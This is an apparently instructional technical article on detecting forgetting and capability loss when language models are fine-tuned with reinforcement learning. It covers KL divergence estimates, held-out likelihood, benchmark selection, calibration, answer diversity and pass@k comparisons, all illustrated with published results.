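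### Estimating the divergence

*Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) compares ways to estimate KL from samples. The usual way to estimate $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$ for two models $p$ and $q$ is to average $\log(p(y)/q(y))$ over responses $y$ sampled from $p$. This is correct on average but noisy, and it can give a negative estimate even though KL can't be negative.

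In the earlier example, probabilities of 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, compared with 0.5 each, gave a divergence of 0.37. If A and B are single tokens, an estimate of that divergence from one sample is 0.59 when the token is A and −1.61 when it is B.

A popular alternative, often called k3, adds $q(y)/p(y) - 1$ to each logarithm. This prevents negative values, but Amini and colleagues found that its variance can be unbounded. They recommend using the whole next-token distribution at every position of the $M$ sampled responses:

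$$\widehat{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n}\sum_{v} p\big(v \mid x, y^{(m)}_{<n}\big)\,\log\frac{p\big(v \mid x, y^{(m)}_{<n}\big)}{q\big(v \mid x, y^{(m)}_{<n}\big)}$$

Here $v$ runs over every token in the vocabulary and $n$ over the positions in a response. In the example above, this method gives 0.37 whichever token the model samples. It is correct on average, and its variance is never higher than that of the simple estimate.

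The direction of KL being estimated determines which model must generate the responses. According to PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, k3 is unbiased only on tokens sampled from the distribution that the user supplies as the sampler. On tokens from any other source, it estimates neither direction of KL. Responses from the updated model can therefore be used to estimate KL(updated ‖ starting), but the direction that did best in *RL's Razor* requires responses from the starting model. A developer can generate those once and score them again at every checkpoint.

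Logging both the total KL divergence per response and the mean per token is useful. If training makes responses longer, the total can rise while the mean falls.

### KL on the training prompts

The trainer already samples responses to the training prompts, so estimating KL(updated ‖ starting) takes little compute beyond scoring those responses with the frozen starting model. To estimate KL(starting ‖ updated), the developer can set aside a few hundred prompts and save the starting model's responses to them.

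A gradual rise in KL divergence is normal, but a sudden jump suggests a bug or a collapse. Lambert shows a healthy GRPO run with no KL penalty, in which KL rose and then fluctuated over about a million sampled responses while the reward increased.

Some of the rise is the unavoidable cost of learning. If the share of correct responses goes from $a_0$ to $a_1$, then KL(updated ‖ starting) per response must be at least

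$$a_1\log\frac{a_1}{a_0} + (1-a_1)\log\frac{1-a_1}{1-a_0}$$

Going from 25% to 75% correct requires a KL divergence of at least 0.55 nats from the starting model. If the measured value is 20 nats, most of the change was more than the higher score required. The excess may be a harmless change of wording, but it justifies a closer look at the responses.

Ziegler and colleagues used a controller that adjusted the KL penalty coefficient $\beta$ to hold KL near a target. The KL curve can then look flat while the pressure to move away from the starting model grows, so $\beta$ needs its own plot. A steady rise in $\beta$ means that the trainer needs an increasingly strong penalty to hold KL near the target.

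KL divergence measured on one set of prompts can't show whether the model's behavior has changed on others. It also has no standard warning threshold. The best guide is earlier runs with the same model and task, if the developer has full test results for the checkpoints from those runs.

### KL on a fixed set of unrelated prompts

Measuring KL(starting ‖ updated) on the starting model's own responses is the closest practical version of the quantity in Luo and colleagues' bound. Before training, the developer collects prompts for uses that matter and saves the starting model's responses. At each checkpoint, both models score the saved responses, and the developer averages the KL separately for each kind of prompt. If no suitable data exists, the starting model can generate it. In the experiments in *Forgetting in Language Models*, a penalty on this direction of KL limited forgetting with self-generated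 text as well as with real data from old tasks.

The set should include tasks closely related to the target task as well as distant ones. In the self-distillation experiments by Wang and colleagues, performance fell most on tasks at an intermediate distance from the training data. For example, accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 62.9% to 58.7% after training on mathematics. Performance on very similar and very distant tasks mostly improved.

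A rise in KL on prompts unrelated to the training task means that the model's behaviour has changed where the reward gave it no reason to. If KL rises only on the training prompts, the change has probably stayed narrow, but if it rises on both sets, the change is spreading. In either case, someone has to read or grade new responses to find out whether they are worse.

Averaging KL over a response can hide a change that makes the answer wrong. Suppose a response has 500 tokens, and the updated model's predictions match the starting model's at every position except the one that gives the answer. At that position, the probability of the correct token falls from 0.9 to 0.1, and a single wrong token has all the remaining probability in both models. The KL there is 1.76, but the mean over the response is only 0.0035. The largest KL in each response is therefore worth logging too. Even then, KL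 misses changes in any ability that the prompts don't exercise.

### Likelihood of held-out text

The developer chooses a fixed set of text that is not in the training data and computes the model's average negative log-likelihood per token on it at each checkpoint. This is the same loss used in pre-training, and computing it requires no sampling or grading. Separate averages for languages, programming code and subject areas are more useful than one overall average. Ouyang and colleagues tracked this loss on pre-training text while fixing problems with InstructGPT.

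For text written by people, the change in loss is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{human}\,\|\,\text{updated}) - \mathrm{KL}(\text{human}\,\|\,\text{starting})$$

The change in loss on a text can be negative, unlike a KL divergence between the two models. A negative change means the updated model predicts the text better than before. A rise in only one category, such as French, suggests where the developer should test. If loss rises in every category, the model may only have specialised in writing like an assistant, which makes ordinary documents less probable under it.

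A small average change can hide a serious local one here too. If the loss rises from 2.30 to 2.32 and the whole rise comes from 1% of the tokens, the model now gives those tokens about a seventh of their former probability. Likelihood also measures how well the model predicts text that someone else wrote. A model may predict the rest of a correct solution well when given most of it, but still fail to write one itself.

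### Small periodic tests

The remaining signal is accuracy on a few hundred fixed questions, with the same prompts and sampling settings every time. Padmanabhan and colleagues give some guidance on which questions to include. They found that the abilities earlier post-training had improved most, such as following instructions, mathematics and programming, tended to suffer most in later fine-tuning. The correlation between the earlier gain and the later loss was 0.83 to 0.98 in three models and 0.56 in a fourth. They studied supervised training, so this is only a starting point for reward training.

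Saving the result for each question shows losses that a stable or rising average would hide. *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026) counted the prompts that a model had previously solved but was currently getting wrong. With GRPO, this count reached roughly 190 of the about 500 prompts that the model had solved at some point. Some of these may not be real losses, because a model that has always solved a problem one time in five will usually fail the next attempt after its first success. Testing each question several times makes the count more meaningful.

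The same experiment measured entropy, which is how evenly the model spreads probability over possible tokens. Entropy fell between steps 50 and 150 of the GRPO run, as forgetting increased. Logging entropy takes little compute, but one run isn't enough to establish whether falling entropy is a reliable warning sign of forgetting.

Small tests can catch a collapse but not a slight decline. With 200 questions and a true accuracy of 70%, the score has a standard error of 3.2 points. Repeated checks during a run also produce false alarms. If each of nine independent checks has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 37%. A low score is therefore a reason to save the checkpoint and repeat the test with more questions before stopping the run.

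## Choosing which abilities to test

A language model can do far more things than anyone can test, so a developer has to choose which abilities to test. The best guide is which abilities earlier training runs damaged. Those runs sometimes made models worse at tasks that closely resembled the target task.

### Perception after training on reasoning

Phan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reasoning Gains*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model, on about 70,000 problems in mathematics and the reading of images and charts. The run lasted 500 steps, rewarded correct answers and a set format, and had no KL penalty. These are the scores before and after:

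| Benchmark | What it tests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| LISA | Locating an object from a description | 65.1 | 57.6 |
| OCRBench v2 | Reading text in images | 39.5 | 38.6 |
| MathVista | Mathematics with pictures | 61.7 | 65.5 |
| MMBench | General image understanding | 71.8 | 77.8 |
| AI2D | Science diagrams | 67.6 | 75.0 |
| MMMU-Pro | Academic questions with images | 25.6 | 33.9 |
| VizWiz | Questions about blind people's photographs | 50.8 | 62.5 |
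| MathVerse | Mathematics with diagrams | 26.3 | 40.7 |
| MathVision | Harder mathematics with pictures | 9.5 | 24.9 |

The average over the nine benchmarks rose by 6.5 points, while the score on LISA fell by 7.6. The model improved on VizWiz and MMBench, which also test perception, so a developer who had used only one of those would have missed the loss. The model fell behind the original on perception after about 100 steps, so a very early check could have missed the loss too.

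Phan and colleagues also compared several published reasoning models with the models they were trained from, using six tests that need little reasoning. Most of the reasoning models did worse at perception and at handling degraded images. MiMo-VL-7B-RL scored close to its starting model, possibly because its training rewarded more than mathematics and reasoning. They list faithfulness among the lost abilities, but their results tables include no test of it.

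The published model Vision-R1-7B scored zero on AI2D, a multiple-choice benchmark on which guessing would have earned some points. The scoring program probably couldn't parse the model's answers, so the zero doesn't measure how well the model understands diagrams.

### How far gains in mathematics carry over

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 reasoning models on three groups of four benchmarks each. The groups covered mathematics, other reasoning tasks such as science questions and programming, and tasks that need little reasoning. The third group consisted of IFEval (following instructions), CoQA (answering questions in a conversation about a passage), MC-TACO (common sense about time) and HaluEval (spotting invented content).

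To measure how far gains in mathematics carry over to another group $g$, they defined a transferability index:

$$\mathrm{TI}_g = 100 \times \frac{\Delta R_g}{\Delta R_{\text{math}}}, \qquad \Delta R_g = \frac{1}{|B_g|}\sum_{b \in B_g}\frac{R_b^{\text{updated}} - R_b^{\text{starting}}}{R_b^{\text{starting}}}$$

Here $B_g$ is the set of benchmarks in the group and $R_b$ is the score on benchmark $b$. A rise from 40 to 50 counts as a gain of 25%. If a model gains 50% on average in mathematics and 10% in another group, the index for that group is 20. A negative index means the model improved in mathematics and got worse in the other group.

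In a controlled experiment, the team started from Qwen3-14B-Base and used the same 47,000 mathematics problems for every run. One copy went through GRPO. Two others went through SFT on a larger Qwen model's correct solutions, which the larger model wrote either with or without its long "thinking" mode. Some of the scores were:

| Benchmark | Starting model | GRPO | SFT, thinking | SFT, no thinking |
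|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 60.4 | 87.8 | 85.0 | 77.2 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 | 48.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 | 23.5 |
| CoQA | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 | 5.3 |
| MC-TACO | 67.7 | 74.0 | 38.2 | 66.1 |
| IFEval | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 | 41.4 |
| HaluEval | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Index for the last four | – | +29.3 | −41.2 | −250.2 |

GRPO looks much safer here, but the SFT runs used a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$, which Joshi and colleagues later found needlessly high for a Llama model. The HaluEval scores also look suspicious, because guessing whether content is invented should be right about half the time. A score of 2.3 probably means most replies weren't in the expected form.

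The index is a poor summary of damage. The "thinking" SFT model lost an average of 65% of its original score on the last four tests, compared with 45% for the other SFT model, but its index is much closer to zero because it gained more in mathematics and the index divides by that gain. Low starting scores also distort the index. Most of the GRPO model's index of +29.3 comes from CoQA, where the starting model scored only 10.0. Without CoQA, the index would be +4.6.

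Huan and colleagues found the same broad pattern in models that other teams had trained. On tasks that need little reasoning, all nine SFT models had a negative index, while five of the six reward-trained models had a positive one. But seven of the SFT models started from instruction-tuned versions, whereas all the reward-trained models started from base models, which had less ability to lose. For example, Qwen2.5-7B scored 80.0 on IFEval with instruction tuning and 47.4 without it.

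The index can hide a reward-trained model's losses on individual tests. DAPO-Qwen-32B had an index of only −6.8, but its IFEval score fell from 83.8 to 59.8 and its HaluEval score from 52.1 to 25.5. General-Reasoner-Qwen3-14B lost 16.5 points on MC-TACO. The paper reports an index of +38.9 for this model, but the scores it lists give −6.5. A developer should therefore check the change on each test before looking at any average or index.

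### Following instructions

Some of the clearest losses in Huan and colleagues' results are on IFEval. In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) also found that reasoning models did worse on IFEval than ordinary instruction-tuned models from the same base, and worse on FollowBench, another test of following instructions.

Neither benchmark is about mathematics, so the unfamiliar subject could have caused some of the difference. Fu and colleagues therefore built MathIF, a set of 420 mathematics problems with one, two or three added instructions, such as answering in Chinese, avoiding commas or staying under 500 words. A program checks whether the response follows each instruction. The strict score counts only responses that follow every instruction, while the looser score is the share of instructions followed. A response that follows one of two instructions gets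 a strict score of 0 and a looser score of 0.5.

The best of the 23 reasoning models, Qwen3-14B, had a strict score of only 50.7%. Adding instructions also made 21 of the models worse at the mathematics. Qwen3-14B's share of correct answers fell from 71.4% to 64.3%. Fu and colleagues report that models followed instructions less well as their reasoning grew longer, perhaps because the instruction was then further from the final answer. Limiting the length of the reasoning helped models follow instructions but led to fewer correct answers.

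A low MathIF score can't show that training made a model worse without a score for the starting model to compare it with. The results include both scores for at least one model, DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, which is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with further reward training on mathematics. DeepScaleR answered more problems correctly without added instructions (58.1% compared with 52.9%), but its strict score was lower (14.5% compared with 17.1%). The drop in strict score is a difference of 11 problems out of 420 and could easily be chance.

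Instructions can also apply to a model's reasoning, for example by specifying its language or length. *ReasonIF* (2025) tested whether open models, including GPT-OSS, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, follow such instructions. The best model followed them in fewer than 25% of its reasoning traces. A test that checks only the final answer would miss these failures.

### Training an agent in one environment

An agent is a model that takes a series of actions, such as calling software tools, and sees the result of each. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) rewarded models for predicting what would happen after an action, not for completing the task. One model trained on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and another on τ² Bench, which simulates customer service. The paper then measured forgetting on six other tests and compared the reward with SFT on the same data:

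| Test | Qwen2.5-7B before | Change, reward | Change, SFT | Qwen3-8B before | Change, reward | Change, SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux (knowledge) | 77.3 | −2.4 | −10.1 | 87.8 | −0.3 | −0.7 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 71.3 | −2.0 | −3.0 | 84.5 | −1.1 | −2.4 |
| MATH-500 | 75.4 | 0.0 | −3.8 | 92.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GSM8K (simple mathematics) | 91.7 | −0.4 | −1.2 | 96.1 | −0.5 | −0.6 |
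| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 32.8 | −4.0 | −7.6 | 59.1 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 19.2 | −2.8 | −3.9 | 43.4 | 0.0 | −2.2 |

Qwen2.5-7B was trained on ALFWorld and Qwen3-8B on τ² Bench, so the second model's smaller losses could be due to either the model or the environment. Reward training caused less forgetting than SFT on nearly every test. Its losses were mostly small, and the largest, on GPQA-Diamond, was eight of 198 questions. But no score rose after it, so the losses are unlikely to be pure noise.

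Training in one environment can have much larger effects on others. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) rewarded two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, for succeeding in one of five environments at a time, then tested them in the other four. Performance improved in 28 of the 40 comparisons and declined in 12.

The largest decline came after training on BabyAI, a grid world in which an agent follows simple commands. The 7-billion-parameter model's score on WebShop, a simulated online shop, fell from 28.6 to 10.3. The 3-billion-parameter model's score rose from 15.3 to 28.4 after the same training. Finding no decline in one model is therefore weak evidence that another will not decline, even within the same family.

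### Rules for building the set

As with the prompts for measuring KL divergence, the tests should include tasks both close to the target and distant from it. Close tasks have much in common with the training data, so an update can raise or lower performance on them a lot. One of the models Huan and colleagues tested, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, improved at mathematics and programming after reward training but fell from 49.2 to 39.1 on GPQA-Diamond. Distant tasks matter because neither the reward nor the usual KL penalty covers them.

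Rare knowledge and languages other than English should have their own tests, since a broad English exam can hide losses in both. Bai and colleagues' large models improved on every test except TriviaQA, and InstructGPT got worse at French translation. Harmon and colleagues also found losses on culture and knowledge items. Questions about obscure facts should ask for a written answer, because a model that can no longer recall a fact may still recognise it among four options. Using translations of the same questions makes it easier to tell a loss in one language from a difference in difficulty.

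Tests of instruction following should cover the format requirements that users depend on, such as a word limit or a table that another program has to read. Some tests should use the target task and others unrelated tasks, because the model may follow the requested format on one kind of task but use the rewarded layout instead on the other.

Long inputs are worth testing when a model is trained on mathematics problems, because these are usually a few sentences long and give the model no practice at finding a fact in a long document. Longer reasoning also takes up space in the context window that the document may need. The simplest test puts the same question and relevant passage into a short input and a long one. If accuracy falls only on the long input, the model can still answer the question but has trouble with the length.

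A test of safe refusal needs both harmful requests that the model should refuse and harmless requests that resemble them, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. If the test included only harmful requests, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Phan and colleagues cite research suggesting that reasoning models are easier to jailbreak (trick into giving harmful answers), so some of the harmful requests should be disguised.

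Some of the questions should be newer than both models' training data. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 60% of a test and can work out half of the rest, for a score of 80%. If fine-tuning reduces its success rate on the questions it hasn't memorised from 50% to 30%, the score falls only to 72%, so a 20-point loss of skill looks like 8 points. The agent study used LiveCodeBench questions from January to April 2025 to limit this problem. Those questions were newer than Qwen2.5-7B, but Qwen3-8B came out at the end of April 2025, so its training data could have included some of them.

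Finally, the starting model's score needs room to fall visibly. Suppose an update halves the odds of a correct answer on every question. A score of 50% falls to 33%, a loss of 17 points, but a score of 96% falls only to 92%. GSM8K was therefore a weak test for Qwen3-8B, which started at 96.1%. A test on which the model starts at 1% is also weak, because the score can fall by at most one point.

One remedy is to drop the questions that the starting model always gets right or always gets wrong. The developer then has to run the starting model again on the remaining questions. Its first scores partly reflect luck, so using them both to choose the questions and to make the comparison would bias the result.

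### An example: a model trained on mathematics

Suppose a team has an instruction-tuned model that handles only text. It trains the model with RLVR on English mathematics problems. A reasonable test set would be:

| Test | What it would reveal | What it would leave uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics newer than the training data | Whether the gain extends to unfamiliar problems | Everything outside mathematics |
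| GPQA-Diamond and recent LiveCodeBench questions | Damage to reasoning close to the target | Long research or software projects |
| MMLU-Redux and a written quiz on obscure facts | Whether the model has trouble recognising facts, recalling them, or both | Subjects that neither test includes |
| The same general questions in English, French, Bengali and Swahili | Losses limited to particular languages | Other languages, and the quality of longer writing |
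| IFEval and MathIF | Whether the model ignores instructions generally or mainly in mathematics | Instructions that build up over a long conversation |
| Questions about a passage, alone and inside a 50,000-token document | Poorer reading, or trouble only with long inputs | Combining evidence from many documents |
| Harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them | Too little refusal, too much, or both | New kinds of attack |
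| τ² Bench | Damage to using tools over several steps | Other tools and environments |

The team runs every test on both models and reports each result separately. If the model could also handle images, the team should test both locating objects and general image understanding, because scores on the two moved in opposite directions in Phan and colleagues' experiment.

Comparing related tests can narrow down the cause of a lower score. If the score falls on MathIF but not on IFEval, the model may be writing solutions in the rewarded way instead of following instructions, but only in mathematics. If scores fall on the written quiz but hold steady on MMLU-Redux, the model may have more trouble recalling facts than recognising them. A fall in every test that requires a particular answer format would suggest a formatting problem, and someone should read the responses before concluding that the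 model has lost the abilities those tests measure.

Even this set leaves out humour, tact, most of the world's languages and most professional work. Its right-or-wrong scores also can't show whether the model has become overconfident, less varied in its answers or less likely to say "I don't know". If the team adjusts its training until the model passes, it is partly optimising for these tests, so good scores on them mean less. The team should set aside some tests of each kind and use them only on the final model.

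## Losses that right-or-wrong scores miss: calibration, variety and abstention

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4 before and after RLHF on the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams, including university entrance tests, medical questions and a sommelier qualification. The average score was 73.7% before and 74.0% after. Scores on individual exams changed more, with 13 rising and 15 falling. The largest fall was on AP Microeconomics, from 90.0% to 76.7%, but that exam had only 30 questions, so the fall amounts to four questions.

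In the same report, before post-training, GPT-4's confidence in its answers to part of MMLU generally matched how often they were right. After post-training, the match was much worse. The comparison covers everything OpenAI did after pre-training, so RLHF may not have caused the whole change.

### Confidence that matches accuracy

A model is calibrated if the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time, and likewise at every other level. OpenAI took GPT-4's confidence from the probabilities it gave to the letters A, B, C and D. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, a tester sorts the answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

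$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\,\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\,\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$ and $N$ is the total. Suppose that two models each answer the same 1,000 questions:

| Model | Questions in bin | Average confidence | Share right | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting | 400 | 95% | 94% | 1 |
| | 400 | 70% | 71% | 1 |
| | 200 | 40% | 40% | 0 |
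| Updated | 800 | 97% | 80% | 17 |
| | 150 | 75% | 52% | 23 |
| | 50 | 45% | 44% | 1 |

Both models get 740 questions right, but the ECE is 0.8 points for the starting model and 17.1 for the updated one.

ECE can be low even when a model's confidence is useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that reported 74% confidence in every answer would have an ECE of zero here. The Brier score reflects this weakness. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. If every answer has the average confidence of its bin, the starting model scores 0.153, the model that always reports 74% scores 0.192, and the updated model scores 0.209.

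A reward for correct answers pushes a model's probabilities away from calibration. Suppose the model can't tell apart a group of two-option questions, and B is right in 60% of them. A calibrated model gives B a probability of 0.6. A model that gives B a probability of $q$ earns an average reward of $0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q$, which is highest when $q = 1$. A KL penalty reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. With $\beta = 0.1$, the reward-tilted policy multiplies the odds of B by $e^{0.2/0.1}$, or 7.4, which raises its probability from the calibrated 0.6 to 0.92.

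The problem is different for confidence that the model states in words. "The answer is 37" and "The answer is 37, but I'm only 40% sure" earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't train the model to state its confidence accurately. Confident wording can still become more common if it tends to accompany right answers, as bullet points did in the earlier example of an unscored habit.

A developer can change this by scoring the stated confidence too. Let $c$ be that confidence and $z$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A suitable reward is $z - (c - z)^2$, which subtracts a Brier penalty. If the answer is right with probability $p$, the average reward is

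$$p - p(1-c)^2 - (1-p)c^2$$

The expected reward has slope $2(p-c)$ in the reported confidence $c$, so the model does best by reporting $c = p$, the answer's actual chance of being right, and earns $p^2$ on average. If that chance is 60%, the model earns 0.36 by reporting 60%, but only 0.20 by reporting certainty. Because $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. The reward applies only to confidence stated on the training questions, so the developer still has to test calibration on other subjects.

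To test calibration, the developer should ask both models the same questions and measure their confidence the same way. On multiple-choice questions, the probability a model assigns to its answer letter works when the model answers immediately. After a long chain of reasoning, that probability can be close to 1 simply because the model has already written its conclusion. The developer can instead sample 20 responses to each question and use the share that agree with the most common answer.

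How much a worse ECE matters depends on how people use the model. If nobody reads the token probabilities, a change in them alone may be harmless. Worse calibration is a serious loss if a program uses those probabilities to decide which answers a person should check, or if users rely on the model's stated confidence. If the developer wanted a less hesitant model, higher confidence is fine on questions where accuracy rose to match, but it is still a loss on questions the model often gets wrong.

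### Variety among answers

In the best-known early study of variety, Kirk and colleagues (2023) found that models trained with RLHF handled unfamiliar prompts better than models trained with supervised fine-tuning, but produced less diverse outputs.

Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, built on that work with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. They applied PPO and three other kinds of preference training, sampled 16 responses to each prompt, and measured variety in three ways:

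- difference in meaning, from the similarity between numerical representations (embeddings) of the responses
- logical difference, from a model that judges whether one response implies another
- difference in wording, from the number of distinct short word sequences, adjusted for length

The average of the three measures was similar across training methods, but the embeddings showed differences that the average hid. It is better to report each measure separately, because a model can express one idea in 16 different wordings or 16 ideas in one rigid format.

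A reward can reduce variety even if training reaches the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective. Suppose ten good answers start out equally likely and a reward model scores one of them 0.1 higher than the others, a gap that might reflect only a slight human preference. With $\beta = 0.02$, the default for InstructGPT, that answer becomes $e^{5} \approx 148$ times as likely as each of the others, and its share rises from 10% to 94%.

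With a reward of 1 or 0, the optimum keeps correct answers in their original proportions, so this explanation doesn't apply. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (Li, Galhotra and Cardie, 2026) shows that correct answers can still disappear because each training step uses only a few samples. Its simulation used a model with 300 possible responses, including two groups of correct ones. In the simplest version, the two groups began with equal probability, about 48% each, and every correct response earned the same reward.

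The groups would have stayed equal with unlimited samples, but with 8, 16 or 32 samples per update they became unequal, generally faster with fewer samples. If five of eight samples happen to come from the first group, two come from the second and one is wrong, the update reinforces the first group more, so the next batch will probably contain even more samples from it.

Li and colleagues also ran 900 trials that included groups of unequal size. In 92.4% of them, one group became so rare within 1,000 steps that the model would produce it less than once per batch on average. Only 2.6% of those groups recovered over the next 200 updates.

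The KL penalty in these trials was too weak to prevent this. Abandoning one of two equally likely answers adds at most 0.69 nats to the KL divergence (see the table in the first section), so with $\beta = 0.01$ the penalty is at most 0.007 units of reward. The simulation leaves out the shared weights of a real network, which might preserve a rare method because other problems use it, or might suppress it faster.

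A reasonable way to test variety in open-ended work is to sample 16 responses from each model to a few hundred prompts, such as requests for stories, names or research ideas. Both models should run at the same temperature, the setting that controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. Someone also has to grade the responses, because incoherent text can look very diverse.

Some narrowing is the purpose of the training. If a model used to give six different wrong answers to a sum and now gives the right one every time, a variety measure will fall even though the model has lost nothing useful. The developer should therefore measure variety only among acceptable responses, and check separately for narrowing on prompts where the training was not meant to cause it. For example, a model trained to write medical summaries in one format has lost useful variety if its short stories also become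 more alike.

### Success within many attempts

For problems with a checkable answer, the standard measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is right. If a model makes $n$ attempts at a problem and gets $c$ right, an unbiased estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ attempts drawn at random from the $n$ are all wrong. With 2 correct attempts out of 10, pass@3 is $1 - 56/120$, or 53%.

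Pass@1 and pass@k can move in opposite directions. Suppose the starting model solves each of two problems 10% of the time, while the updated model solves the first 80% of the time and never solves the second. Pass@1 rises from 10% to 40%. But with seven or more attempts per problem, the starting model scores higher, because its pass@k approaches 100% while the updated model's cannot exceed 50%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, reported this pattern across mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. RL-trained models scored higher at $k = 1$, but their starting models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of undergraduate problems, a 32-billion-parameter starting model scored about 9 points higher than its RL-trained version at 128 attempts. During one training run,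 pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

They concluded that RLVR makes a model find its existing solutions more reliably but teaches it no new ones. They also tried two remedies. Raising the RL-trained model's temperature until its outputs were as random as the starting model's helped slightly but didn't close the gap. Adding a small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower.

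#### Were the starting models guessing?

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, replied that pass@k gives credit for lucky guesses. A model with hundreds of attempts can reach the right number through bad reasoning. They proposed CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought are correct. They used another language model to judge the reasoning. On this measure, DAPO-Qwen-32B beat its starting model at every number of attempts up to 1,024. Yue and colleagues had also tested a 32-billion-parameter DAPO model, and found that the starting model overtook it with enough attempts when only the answers counted.

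Wen and colleagues also proved that GRPO reinforces correct reasoning on average. Let $\alpha$ be the chance of a right answer after correct reasoning, $\beta$ the chance after incorrect reasoning (not the KL coefficient), and $p_c$ the share of responses with correct reasoning. In a large group of samples, a response with correct reasoning has an expected advantage of $(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the reward. This is positive whenever $\alpha > \beta$. The theorem needs groups large enough to contain correct reasoning, so it gives little assurance that training will preserve a method the model uses once in 500 attempts.

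Guessing is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Yue and colleagues saw the same crossover in programming, where a program can hardly pass every unit test by luck. They also read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model had solved. The starting model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the RL-trained model for 23. But these manual checks covered only a few dozen problems, and GSM8K is easy.

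The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a more theoretical argument that RL can't extend a model's abilities because it never introduces tokens outside the starting model's distribution. But a language model gives every token some probability, so the argument works only if "outside" means too unlikely to sample in practice, and whether tokens are that unlikely has to be measured.

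#### Which crossovers hold up

Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, retested the crossovers with stricter statistics. The points on a pass@k curve all come from the same responses, so separate error bars at each $k$ can't show that two curves cross. Yang required simultaneous evidence that the updated model was ahead at some smaller $k$ and behind at some larger one. Of nine public models tested with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per response, only one narrowly met this standard, and it no longer did after a correction for the number of comparisons.

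A tight token limit hid the starting model's advantage. At 8,000 tokens, DeepScaleR-1.5B's starting model hit the limit on 30.6% of its responses, compared with 12.2% for DeepScaleR itself, and unfinished responses counted as wrong. On the same 1,000 problems, the curves did not cross at 8,000 tokens, crossed at 16,000 but without statistical support, and clearly crossed at 32,000.

Yang then used 1,060 competition problems that were not in DeepScaleR's training data, with the 32,000-token limit. Two models with 1.5 billion parameters led their starting models at first but fell behind with more attempts, DeepScaleR somewhere between 11 and 61 attempts. For two 7-billion-parameter models, the results did not support a loss. In separate training runs from one small Qwen model, all four GRPO versions fell behind the starting model at about 200 attempts and stayed behind up to 4,096, while an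 SFT version stayed ahead throughout.

The losses were concentrated in a few problems. One starting model solved each of two competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, it solved one of them in 105 attempts and the other in none. On average, RLVR improved performance on hard problems. The deficit at large $k$ came from the 2–3% of previously solved problems on which the updated model kept giving the same wrong answer. Over 99% of the responses ended normally with an answer, so these were not formatting failures. Even when given up to 4,096 tokens of a correct solution, the model still failed to solve most of these problems.

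Yang's results support a narrower claim than the original one, that RLVR can make some solvable problems practically unsolvable but doesn't always. A plotted crossover is weak evidence by itself, and the objection about lucky guesses still applies to any comparison that scores only final answers.

A developer should run pass@k on both models with the same problems and a token limit that rarely cuts off either one, and report how often each model hit the limit. Yang found that, for a fixed budget, adding problems gives far more statistical power than adding attempts per problem. A list of the problems that the starting model solved repeatedly and the updated model never solved is also useful.

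The relevant $k$ is the number of attempts that people will use. Someone who reads only the first answer benefits from a higher pass@1, even if pass@256 is lower. A drop in pass@100 hurts a company that generates 100 programs and keeps one that passes its tests. It also hurts a team that plans more RLVR, because GRPO provides no training signal on a problem when every sampled response is wrong.

### Saying "I don't know"

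If a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.05 on average and "I don't know" scores 0, so the model maximizes its expected score by always guessing. If a wrong answer instead loses $w$ points, an answer with probability $p$ of being right scores $p - w(1-p)$ on average. Answering then beats abstaining only if $p$ is above $w/(1+w)$, which is 50% for $w = 1$ and 75% for $w = 3$.

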